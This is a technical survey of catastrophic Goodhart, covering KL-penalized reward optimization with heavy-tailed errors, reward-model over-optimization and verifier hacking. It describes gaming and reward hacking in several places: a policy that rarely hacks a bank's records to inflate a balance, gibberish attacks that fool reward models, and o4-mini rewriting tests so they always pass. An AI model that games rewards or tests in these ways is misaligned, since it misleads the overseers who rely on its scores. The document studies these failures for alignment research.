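The assumption about V matters, especially for safety, because the inequality limits only increases in V. Limiting decreases requires the lower tail of V to be light as well. Suppose every response scoring above 100,000 also does a million points of damage. The reference policy produces these responses with probability 10^-15, so they lower its average utility by a billionth of a point. In the policy that produces them once in 10,000 outputs, they lower it by 100 points, yet the KL divergence is still 0.0024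 nats. The 2024 post mentions this case and notes that a heavy-tailed true utility could even go to minus infinity.

When true utility and the error are both heavy-tailed, KL divergence puts essentially no restriction on the average of either, according to a reply in the discussion under that post. At negligible divergence, utility could stay finite while the error went to infinity, both could go to infinity, or utility could go to infinity while the error went to minus infinity.

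### From reward distributions to language models

Theorem 1 concerns the probabilities of rewards, and Theorem 3 extends it to policies that assign probabilities to tokens, as language models do. Generating text is a simple kind of decision process in which the state is the text so far, each action appends one token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues prove that if reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy in such a process, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

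They multiply the probability of every complete response by one of two factors, depending only on whether its reward is above t. Responses with the same reward therefore keep their relative probabilities. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two distributions of responses then equals the divergence between the two distributions of rewards, which is small by Theorem 1.

A model that generates one token at a time could produce these responses. After each partial response, it would give each possible next token the probability that token has among the reweighted responses that start that way. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives exactly its reweighted probability. The average divergence per token is no larger than the divergence of the whole response, so it is small too.

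Most of the time, this policy behaves exactly as the reference would. In the table's row for a threshold of 100,000, it gives an extreme response once in 10,000 outputs, so someone who reads 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing none. The post gives the example of an agent trained to maximize expected wealth. Its optimal policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank's records to show an enormous balance, which would be worth very little to the people it works for.

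Strictly speaking, no real language model meets the theorem's condition. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum, and a bounded distribution can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range. In the Pareto example with a threshold of 1,000, rewards in the low thousands are enough. If no response scores above 100, a policy that gives extreme responses 1% of the time gains at most about a point from them.

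### Whether training would find these policies

With a heavy-tailed reward, there is no tilted optimum to compute and evaluate, as there is with a light-tailed one, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite. Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the reference, which is at least exp(t/β)·p(t) for every t, and by the definition of a heavy tail this lower bound goes to infinity as t grows. Raising β doesn't help. In the Pareto example with β = 1,000, far above the values in ordinary use, responses scoring above 100,000 alone contribute at least 10^28 to Z.

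The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, and a policy can always improve on its current value. Some policies do so with a divergence near zero, and others by moving very far from the reference. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove the first kind exists but don't show that training would produce it. They write that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, which might allow true utility to grow too.

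Training may not find the low-divergence policies directly, partly because the responses they rely on are so rare. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses the model has produced. If a run sampled 10 million responses from the reference, the chance that they would include one with a probability of 10^-15 is about one in 100 million. But they would include about ten that score above 100, which have a probability of one in a million. If training reinforced those, and still higher-scoring responses resembled them, the policy could reach the extremes in steps. Kwa and colleagues produced a failure of this general kind in a small model by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to its reward.

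They also describe settings where they think catastrophic Goodhart is likely. In one, training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL divergence. With heavy tails, a policy can get arbitrarily close to the function's upper limit with almost no divergence. Any nearly optimal policy must then have a divergence near zero, so by Theorem 2 its true utility is close to the reference policy's. Bounding each individual reward, instead of applying a bounded function to the average, makes the tails light and prevents the problem.

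Their second setting is a fixed KL budget, or a penalty that adjusts itself to reach a target divergence, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. They use a toy model in which training can change the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of reward hacking, and the score each hack receives. Suppose 1% of responses are hacks and each scores 100,000, so hacking adds 1,000 points to the average. Making hacks half as common would lose 500 points, while giving up all the improvement in ordinary responses might lose two or three. When the KL limit forces a tradeoff, giving up quality therefore loses less reward. They conclude that true utility probably ends up near its reference level, but they offer this as a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

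Any training method that increases a KL-penalized, heavy-tailed reward makes the proxy reward very large. A more general worry is that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can lower true utility when it competes with the proxy for the same limited resources.

Developers might also notice the problem. A reader of the 2024 post objected that a model would have to encounter some of the extreme rewards during training to learn from them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite their rarity should be easy to catch as outliers. The reply conceded that this was fair, and the post now calls such a policy "difficult" rather than "impossible" to distinguish from the reference. The remaining concern was that models trained with future methods might learn to pursue high reward in situations they never met in training, or learn through internal processes that people can't inspect.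 For present methods, the objection seems right, because a developer who logs every reward would see a score of 100,000 among scores near 1.

The post also distinguishes these rare failures from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it judges that it can succeed in acting against its developers. A catastrophic Goodhart policy can arise without a hidden goal or any understanding of its situation. It produces extreme responses at a low rate because doing so gives a high average reward for little KL divergence, and the rate does not depend on when an attack would work.

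### Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility

Kwa and colleagues also give a more hopeful result. In Theorem 4, they claim that if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, true utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty strength β goes to zero. Error must also be independent of utility, a condition they make clear in the surrounding text but omit from the printed theorem.

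Independence helps because the tilt factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference, each is tilted separately, and the error drops out of the formula for average utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[V e^{V/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]}.$$

As β falls, this average gives more weight to higher values of V, and because V has no upper bound, the average increases without limit. For example, if V and X are both Gaussian with variance 1, each averages 1/β under the optimal policy, so half of any gain in proxy reward is a real gain in V.

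But the argument works only if E[exp(U/β)] is finite at every β, and a light-tailed distribution guarantees this only for large enough β. Suppose V is a standard Gaussian and X is exponential with a mean of 1. Both are light-tailed, V is unbounded, and the distribution of U is continuous, so the theorem's conditions hold. Yet E[exp(X/β)] is infinite whenever β is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists in that range and the limit as β goes to zero is undefined. As β approaches 1 from above, the average error goes to infinity, while average true utility equals 1/β and so never exceeds 1.

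At β = 1.1, this policy's average proxy reward has risen by 10.9 and its true utility by 0.91, at a divergence of 8.0 nats. With a Gaussian error of the same variance, 8.0 nats would raise true utility by 2.8. The exponential error therefore doesn't cause catastrophic Goodhart, since true utility improves and the divergence is substantial, but it prevents true utility from improving without limit.

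The printed proof also has a gap. It splits the optimal policy's responses at their median proxy reward and bounds average utility from below by a sum of two terms. One term is half the average utility, which the proof assumes is infinite, but that is the result to be proved. The factorized formula gives a valid argument when error and utility are independent and E[exp(U/β)] is finite at every β. Gaussian and bounded errors meet the second condition as long as E[exp(V/β)] is also finite at every β.

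### Selecting responses above a threshold

The group first studied a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward is at least t, for example by sampling from the reference until a response passes. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) presented the main finding, that when the error is independent of utility, strong optimization is dangerous if the error is heavy-tailed and safe if it is light-tailed. Its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gave precise conditions, which reappear in the paper as Theorems 5 and 6.

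This kind of selection moves the policy far from the reference. The KL divergence between them is ln(1/P(U ≥ t)), which is 20.7 nats if one response in a billion reaches the threshold t. So these theorems are also relevant to the possibility that training moves the policy far from the reference while true utility improves.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which average true utility doesn't improve. The error is independent of the true utility V, and V has a finite average. The error is also subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of V is lighter than the error's by a factor of more than t. Under these conditions, the average true utility of responses that pass the threshold t approaches its reference value as t goes to infinity.

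The proof divides the responses that pass according to their true utility V. Most have a moderate V and an enormous error X. The error's tail is so flat that an error above t − 1 is barely more likely than one above t, so a slightly better response is barely more likely to pass. Responses with very low utility are rare and need an even larger error. Responses where V and X are both large are too unlikely to matter, because passing through one extreme error is more probable than passing through two moderately large values. The rest have V close to or above t, and they are even rarer because V has a lighter tail.

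If true utility V is Gaussian with variance 1 and the error is Pareto with tail t^-3, responses with a proxy reward above 10 have an average true utility of about 0.31, while those above 1,000 average 0.003. Moderate selection therefore raises true utility slightly, but stronger selection removes the gain. If the error were instead Gaussian with the same variance as V, the average at a threshold of 10 would be about 5.

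Theorem 6 gives conditions under which average true utility goes to infinity as the selection threshold rises. The error and the true utility V must again be independent, and V must have a finite average and no upper limit. The chance that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, must also go to zero as t grows.

This is because, for any level c, a response with utility below c needs an error at least one point larger to pass the threshold than a response with utility above c + 1 does. Under the theorem's condition, the chance of that extra point of error falls toward zero as the threshold rises, so eventually nearly all the responses that pass have a utility of at least c. Since this holds for every c, their average utility grows without bound.

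The condition excludes exponential errors, for which the ratio is always e^-1, about 0.37. With an exponential error and a Gaussian V, average utility approaches 1 as the threshold rises, the same ceiling as in the counterexample to Theorem 4. The advice to optimize freely when errors are light-tailed therefore needs this stricter condition.

### When error and utility are related

The reassuring results, Theorems 4 and 6, both require the error to be independent of true utility, a condition that Kwa and colleagues say practice seems to violate. A footnote in their paper shows that the weaker condition of an unbiased proxy, where the error averages zero at every level of true utility, isn't enough. In the footnote's example, true utility V is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The error is Gaussian with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and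 its errors are light-tailed. But a high proxy score is much more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre response than from an excellent response, so nearly all the responses that pass a high threshold have a utility between −1 and 1.

The footnote gives the limit of average utility as 0, but the limit is 1. Responses with utility near 1 need slightly less error to pass the threshold, and with Gaussian errors they come to dominate the responses that pass as the threshold rises. The example still works, because average utility levels off at 1 rather than growing without bound as in Theorem 6.

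Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. In their first case, goal and error are jointly Gaussian with variances a and b and a covariance of k. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average of the goal is approximately

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+2k}\,m.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so the goal keeps rising with the proxy. Among the selected cases, the correlation between the goal and the proxy goes to zero, but the goal still improves. They call this benign Goodhart.

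Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad ones. The fraction is then −1/4, and true utility falls by one point for every four points of proxy reward gained. The ratio is the same under a KL penalty. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 4 points of proxy reward and loses 1 point of true utility, with a divergence of 4 nats. Every distribution in this example is Gaussian, so light tails alone don't ensure that optimizing the proxy increases true utility.

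Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. In one version, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². Among cases where the proxy exceeds 100, the goal averages about 0.0001, and this average goes to zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this strong Goodhart because selection drives the goal to its minimum, whereas under Theorem 5 the goal would only return to its average. Surprisingly, within this family a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because the way they link the two quantities then pairs a given large error with a smaller goal.

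The outcome can be even worse when the goal has no lower limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for the measure sends the goal to minus infinity, even though the error has an average of zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal. Checking only the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

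Assuming independence therefore makes the favorable theorems possible, but it can also understate the harm in the unfavorable ones. Optimization fails to improve utility when extreme errors are independent of it, and can leave the policy worse than the reference when those errors tend to accompany harmful responses. According to the reply to the question about two heavy tails in the discussion under the 2024 post, errors are likely to be heavy-tailed and dependent on utility, so the result depends mostly on how good the responses with the largest errors are. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence explains why over-optimization occurs with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

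## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

The theorems on heavy-tailed errors matter for a real training run only if its reward errors are heavy-tailed. Because nobody observes those errors in ordinary training, researchers measure the tail of the reward model's scores instead. If the scores U are light-tailed, the errors X probably are too, since a heavy-tailed X would normally show up in the sum U = V + X. Kwa and colleagues note an exception, in which V and X are both heavy-tailed but cancel out, though they don't expect it in practice. The exception matters for safety because a response that does enormous harm but gets an ordinary score has a hugely negative V and an equally large positive X, and no measurement of scores would reveal it. Since its score is ordinary, training would not particularly favor or discourage such a response.

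### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. One was a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens, which were 1,024 tokens long in Starling's case. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat wrote, each starting from five random tokens. The Llama text is the more relevant test because the theorems concern rewards under a reference policy, and no developer would use a random-token generator as the reference policy.

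They judged the tails partly with Q–Q (quantile–quantile) plots, which sort the observed scores and plot each one against the value expected at that rank in a sample from a reference distribution. A straight line means the two distributions have the same shape. The exponential distribution is a useful reference because it lies on the border between light and heavy tails. The upper end of a plot against it curves upward for a heavy-tailed sample and downward for a sample with tails lighter than exponential.

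They also used the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the (k+1)th highest. If the probability that a score exceeds t falls like t^-a, this average is close to 1/a over a wide range of k, so researchers plot it against k and look for a level stretch. For the Pareto reward with tail t^-3, the average would level off near 0.33. For a light-tailed reward, it keeps drifting toward zero as k shrinks.

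The results mostly pointed to light tails. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama text both looked roughly normal. For the Llama text, the exponential Q–Q plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never leveled off. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential Q–Q plot, which had an outlier, fit either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores but fluctuated further down. Taken at face value, 0.20 means a heavy tail of t^-5, but adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues read the Hill plot as consistent with light tails.

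Samples of this size reveal little about the far tail. A response with a probability of one in a million has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples. Yet if its score were extreme, a policy could raise the mean reward a great deal by producing it more often, with very little KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), a faster version of a method for finding text that gets chatbots to ignore their safety training. ACG uses gradients to select candidate replacement tokens at each position and keeps replacements that raise the score. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, while they report an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama assigned this sequence a log probability of −1,339.7, or about −10 per token. That is nearly as unlikely as the sequence would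 be if every token were picked uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

Suppose a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise wrote as Llama does. Its KL divergence from Llama would be 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019 points. The paper gives this gain as 0.02571, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them, probably because of a sign error. Either gain is negligible. A policy with the same KL divergence could give only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise a Gaussian reward by 4.8 standard deviations.

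Any real reward model's scores have a maximum, so they can be heavy-tailed only in the effective sense, which requires them to get large enough. One way to judge what is large enough is to calculate how much reward a policy gains per nat. Raising a response from probability p to probability q adds roughly q·ln(q/p) nats, so the gain per nat is the response's lead over the average score divided by ln(q/p). With a truly heavy-tailed reward, this ratio has no upper limit. It is about 100 points per nat in the Pareto example with a threshold of 1,000, but only 0.0014 for the ACG sequence. Even the weaker of the two penalties that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization, 0.03 points per nat, would stop a policy from using that sequence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say that stronger methods might find higher rewards.

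### Evidence from 2026

Zhang and colleagues report that scores from widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained for. Scores from their own half-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preference data, were also close to normally distributed, so they had to make the reward heavy-tailed artificially for their main experiments.

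*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes TOMPA, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find token sequences that a reward model badly overrates. Unlike earlier attacks of this type, TOMPA is not restricted to human-readable text. One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. Uniformly random tokens received low rewards, but in one version of the attack all 800 evaluated responses scored higher than the corresponding answers from GPT-5, even though people can recognize the attack's responses as gibberish. The low scores of 30,000 random sequences are therefore weak evidence about the highest scores that optimization can find. The attack demonstrates large errors but does not establish whether they are heavy-tailed, because a response can outscore GPT-5 without an enormous score.

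Zhang and colleagues examined that tail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack the same Skywork model, with a KL penalty of strength 1, and computed the average of exp(t·U) over the resulting scores for a range of t. As t increased, this average grew faster than it would for a standard normal distribution. Scores from a different reward model, which read the decoded text and had no influence on training, first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

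So a recent reward model under attack can have scores with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This isn't enough to meet the theorems' heavy-tail condition, because an exponential distribution also has a heavier upper tail than a normal one but is light-tailed. The scores also came from a policy that was learning to exploit the reward model, while the theorems concern scores under the reference policy. A policy in training may produce a mixture of ordinary and inflated scores with a long upper tail even if the reference policy almost never produces the inflated ones.

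### Over-optimization and the KL penalty

Reward models are vulnerable to over-optimization whatever their tails look like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which avoided paying people to judge every policy. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized language models against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score stands in for true utility, so the experimenters could measure both U and V.

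They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with the initial score set to zero. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report already uses β for the penalty strength.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

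Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using results with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably fails near there. It is therefore not evidence either way about policies with almost no divergence, which are the ones the heavy-tail theorems describe.

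Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs, but varied it in one experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Adding a penalty increased the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

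In this setup, the penalty could protect true utility only by keeping the policy from going past the peak, so developers would need to know where the peak is. They can't find it from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall. They also can't reuse one method's KL limit for another, because reinforcement learning reached its peak and over-optimized at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

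The same pattern appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so these data don't determine the exact formula.

The amount of preference data also affects how much optimization a proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, when gold rewards are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gain in gold reward is at most

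$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit on the gain. Even if every response is relevant to every prompt, the logarithm is only 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

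Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Since the theory assumes Gaussian rewards, the good fit is indirect evidence for light tails in a recent reward model. However, it doesn't distinguish well between Gaussian and exponential rewards. For exponential rewards, the best of many responses improves in proportion to ln M, and that curve fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit badly, but this is evidence only against extremely heavy tails. With a tail of t^-3, their construction would give growth like M^(1/6), which they didn't test. The fit is also to the gold scores,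 while the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart depend on the errors.

### How light-tailed errors can lower true utility

Independent Gaussian errors can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw, because with such errors a higher proxy score still brings some real improvement. The group mainly attributes the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves away from the proxy's training data and features that used to predict quality no longer do. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy eventually writes answers that are too long.

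A toy model of this example, with invented numbers, produces the same rise and fall with only light tails. Let L be a measure of length that is Gaussian under the reference, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is U = L and true utility is V = L − 0.2L², so extra length helps at first and then does harm. Under the reference, the proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.96, and the error, X = 0.2L², is light-tailed with mean 0.2. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy moves the mean of L to 1/β and leaves its variance unchanged, which gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the reference.

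| KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 12.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 28.1 | 7.5 | −3.75 |

The gain in true utility is d(1.41 − 0.4d), the same form as the best-of-n curve. The proxy rises linearly in d, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed at higher divergences. True utility falls because the error depends on true utility, and the longest answers have both the largest errors and the most harm. V also has an upper limit in this example, but if the errors were independent, true utility would only level off as it approached that limit. The proxy is exactly Gaussian under the reference, so testing its tail there would not reveal the problem.

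Kwa and colleagues also suspect that a reward model's errors are related to human preferences. They think a policy optimized toward high error may activate features in the proxy that people dislike. But they suggest it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to those preferences, so that high-scoring responses would at least be no worse than others. Removing one known source of error may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse.

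They are also compatible with heavy tails. Better search methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. A rise and then a fall in true utility doesn't rule this out, because selection with independent heavy-tailed errors can also raise true utility slightly and then lose the gain. But independent errors would bring true utility back only to its starting level, while the fitted curves keep falling below it. The gold-model design would let researchers test for heavy tails directly by subtracting the gold score from the proxy score for each response and examining the tail of the resulting errors.

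### The dispute over future rewards

Kwa and colleagues expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely because future training may reward real-world results instead of a network's rating of a text, and many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent rewarded in proportion to its profit. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and if developers limited the reward to a fixed range, the agent would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

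This example is better evidence for heavy-tailed rewards than for heavy-tailed errors. Real profit is close to what the agent's owners want, so when profit is extreme, V is usually extreme too. Catastrophic Goodhart requires extreme rewards that don't come from high V, such as a profit that exists only because of an accounting mistake. A reward with no natural upper limit does make such mistakes more dangerous, because a single one can add more to the reward than any real trade.

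In a 2024 online discussion of the theorems, a commenter said they expected both utility and error to be extremely heavy-tailed, to a similar degree, and asked why error should have the heavier tail. The commenter argued that in that case, without independence, the theory predicts almost nothing, and the outcome could be catastrophic, harmless or even better than expected. One of the researchers behind the theorems replied that a prediction requires some assumption about how utility and error are related, but called independence "pretty unrealistic", although the group's results on threshold selection assume it.

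The researcher expected error to have the heavier tail because Goodhart's law is common in the real world, most metrics work only because people notice when they go wrong and improve them, and reward hacks in reinforcement learning often get very high scores. These reasons come from experience rather than measurements of the tails, and the argument is strongest when the reward function stays fixed. According to the reply, though, errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers continually update it with new data.

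The reinforcement learning curve gives a rough estimate of how much updating could help. Suppose developers divide a run into k stages of equal length in d and train a new reward model for each. Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k, assuming a and b are the same at every stage and the distances add up. Ten stages instead of one would add 2.3·b·d. The formula must fail for very large k. Updating also doesn't reduce the losses from independent noise, which they attribute to a. They advise caution in extrapolating any of these curves, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for models that are.

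## Pass/fail rewards and what the trained policy inherits from the base model

A verifier gives every response a reward of 0 or 1, so its rewards have no tail and catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. Models trained against verifiers still learn to hack them, because a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one. At the optimum of KL-penalized training, the ratio of wrong to right answers among those that pass for a given prompt is the same as in the reference policy.

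### Why accepted errors keep their share

Two responses to the same prompt that both pass have the same U, so the tilted optimum multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\qquad\text{whenever } U(x,y_1)=U(x,y_2).$$

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter. It changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their probabilities relative to each other.

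Suppose that on some prompt, 8% of the reference policy's answers are correct and pass, 2% are wrong but pass, and the other 90% fail. The table gives the optimum at several penalty strengths.

| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 4.6% | 76.8% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 36.1% | 9.0% | 54.9% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 14.2% | 1.58 |
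| 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.04% | 2.30 |

Lowering β makes correct answers and accepted errors both more common, but the ratio between them is four to one at every value of β. A stronger penalty therefore makes accepted errors rarer only by making correct answers rarer too.

Whether the result is an improvement depends on how harmful an accepted error is. It may do more damage than a rejected answer, since a hidden bug in a program usually takes longer to notice than a crash. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and an accepted error −c, training changes the average value of a response from 0.08 − 0.02c to 0.80 − 0.20c. This multiplies the value by ten, whether it is positive or negative. If c is above 4, the reference policy was already doing slightly more harm than good on this prompt, and the trained policy does ten times as much net harm.

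The result holds for each prompt separately, but pooling answers across prompts can mislead. For example, the reference might answer an easy prompt correctly 49% of the time and hack it 1% of the time, and do each 0.5% of the time on a hard prompt. Hacks then make up 3% of all passing answers. After a perfect filter has pushed both pass rates to nearly 100%, hacks make up 26%, because the hard prompt contributes more of the passing answers. The share of hacks among each prompt's passing answers hasn't changed. A rising share of hacks in a training log is therefore weak evidence that training amplified hacking on any particular prompt. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would add 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they report averages of the per-prompt shares instead.

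A drop in accuracy while the pass rate rises is better evidence that something other than filtering is changing the policy. The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the largest available factor, so if the verifier accepts all correct answers, no correct answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

### How much more likely one response can become

The same formula limits the density ratio. For a verifier that accepts a fraction a of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, an accepted response becomes more likely by a factor of

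$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{a+(1-a)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

This factor cannot exceed 1/a or exp(1/β). In the example above, a is 10%, so no response becomes more than ten times as likely, however weak the penalty is. The exp(1/β) limit matters on prompts where almost nothing passes. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001 it is about 10^434, which is too large to be a practical limit.

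Suppose the reference policy can barely solve a problem, producing one correct answer per billion attempts and one hack per million. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy hacks on 2.2% of attempts. At β = 0.05, it hacks on 99.7%. Hacks become common around β = 0.072, where exp(1/β) equals one million. A strong enough penalty therefore protects against rare hacks, but developers would need to know how rare the hacks are to choose β. A run that samples eight responses per prompt will probably never produce a one-in-a-million hack on a given problem, so limited sampling may keep the policy from learning the hack even when the penalty is too weak to prevent it.

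Hacks are most likely to make up the majority of passes on problems like this one, because honest passes are rare. Even strong models sometimes cheat on such problems. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote solutions to a number puzzle and occasionally cheated on problems it had failed to solve, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

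### A multiplication task with every probability known

Real training may never reach the optimum. It takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and every step changes weights that the model uses for all prompts. Li and colleagues built a task small enough to measure how this affects accepted errors.

Their 64 prompts ask for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses are the 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every response to every prompt exactly at every step. They first trained the model, a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters, to answer some prompts correctly most of the time and others almost never. Particular wrong answers made up 3% of its training target. The verifier accepted the correct answer to each prompt and one of these planted wrong answers.

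The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. At one extreme, each prompt had its own, and at the other, all 64 prompts shared one. The verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so its error rate stayed the same. Before reinforcement learning, accepted wrong answers made up 12.8% of the passing probability on an average prompt, and perfectly filtering for answers that passed would have left that share unchanged.

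After 400 training steps, the wrong-answer rate was 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all prompts shared one. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. These figures are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The learning rate was chosen by verifier reward alone, as a developer without the true answers would have to choose it. The 16.0% average is uncertain because one run ended at 56% and the median was 11%, which is below the starting value.

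The explanation lies in how policy-gradient training scores a response. It compares the reward with the average reward on that prompt, which for a verifier is the pass rate, a. An accepted response gets a push of 1 − a and a rejected one a push of −a. If the model gives the same wrong string equally often on all N prompts, m of them accept it, and an update on one prompt affects all the others equally, the pushes add up to something proportional to

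$$m(1-a)-(N-m)\,a = N\left(\frac{m}{N}-a\right).$$

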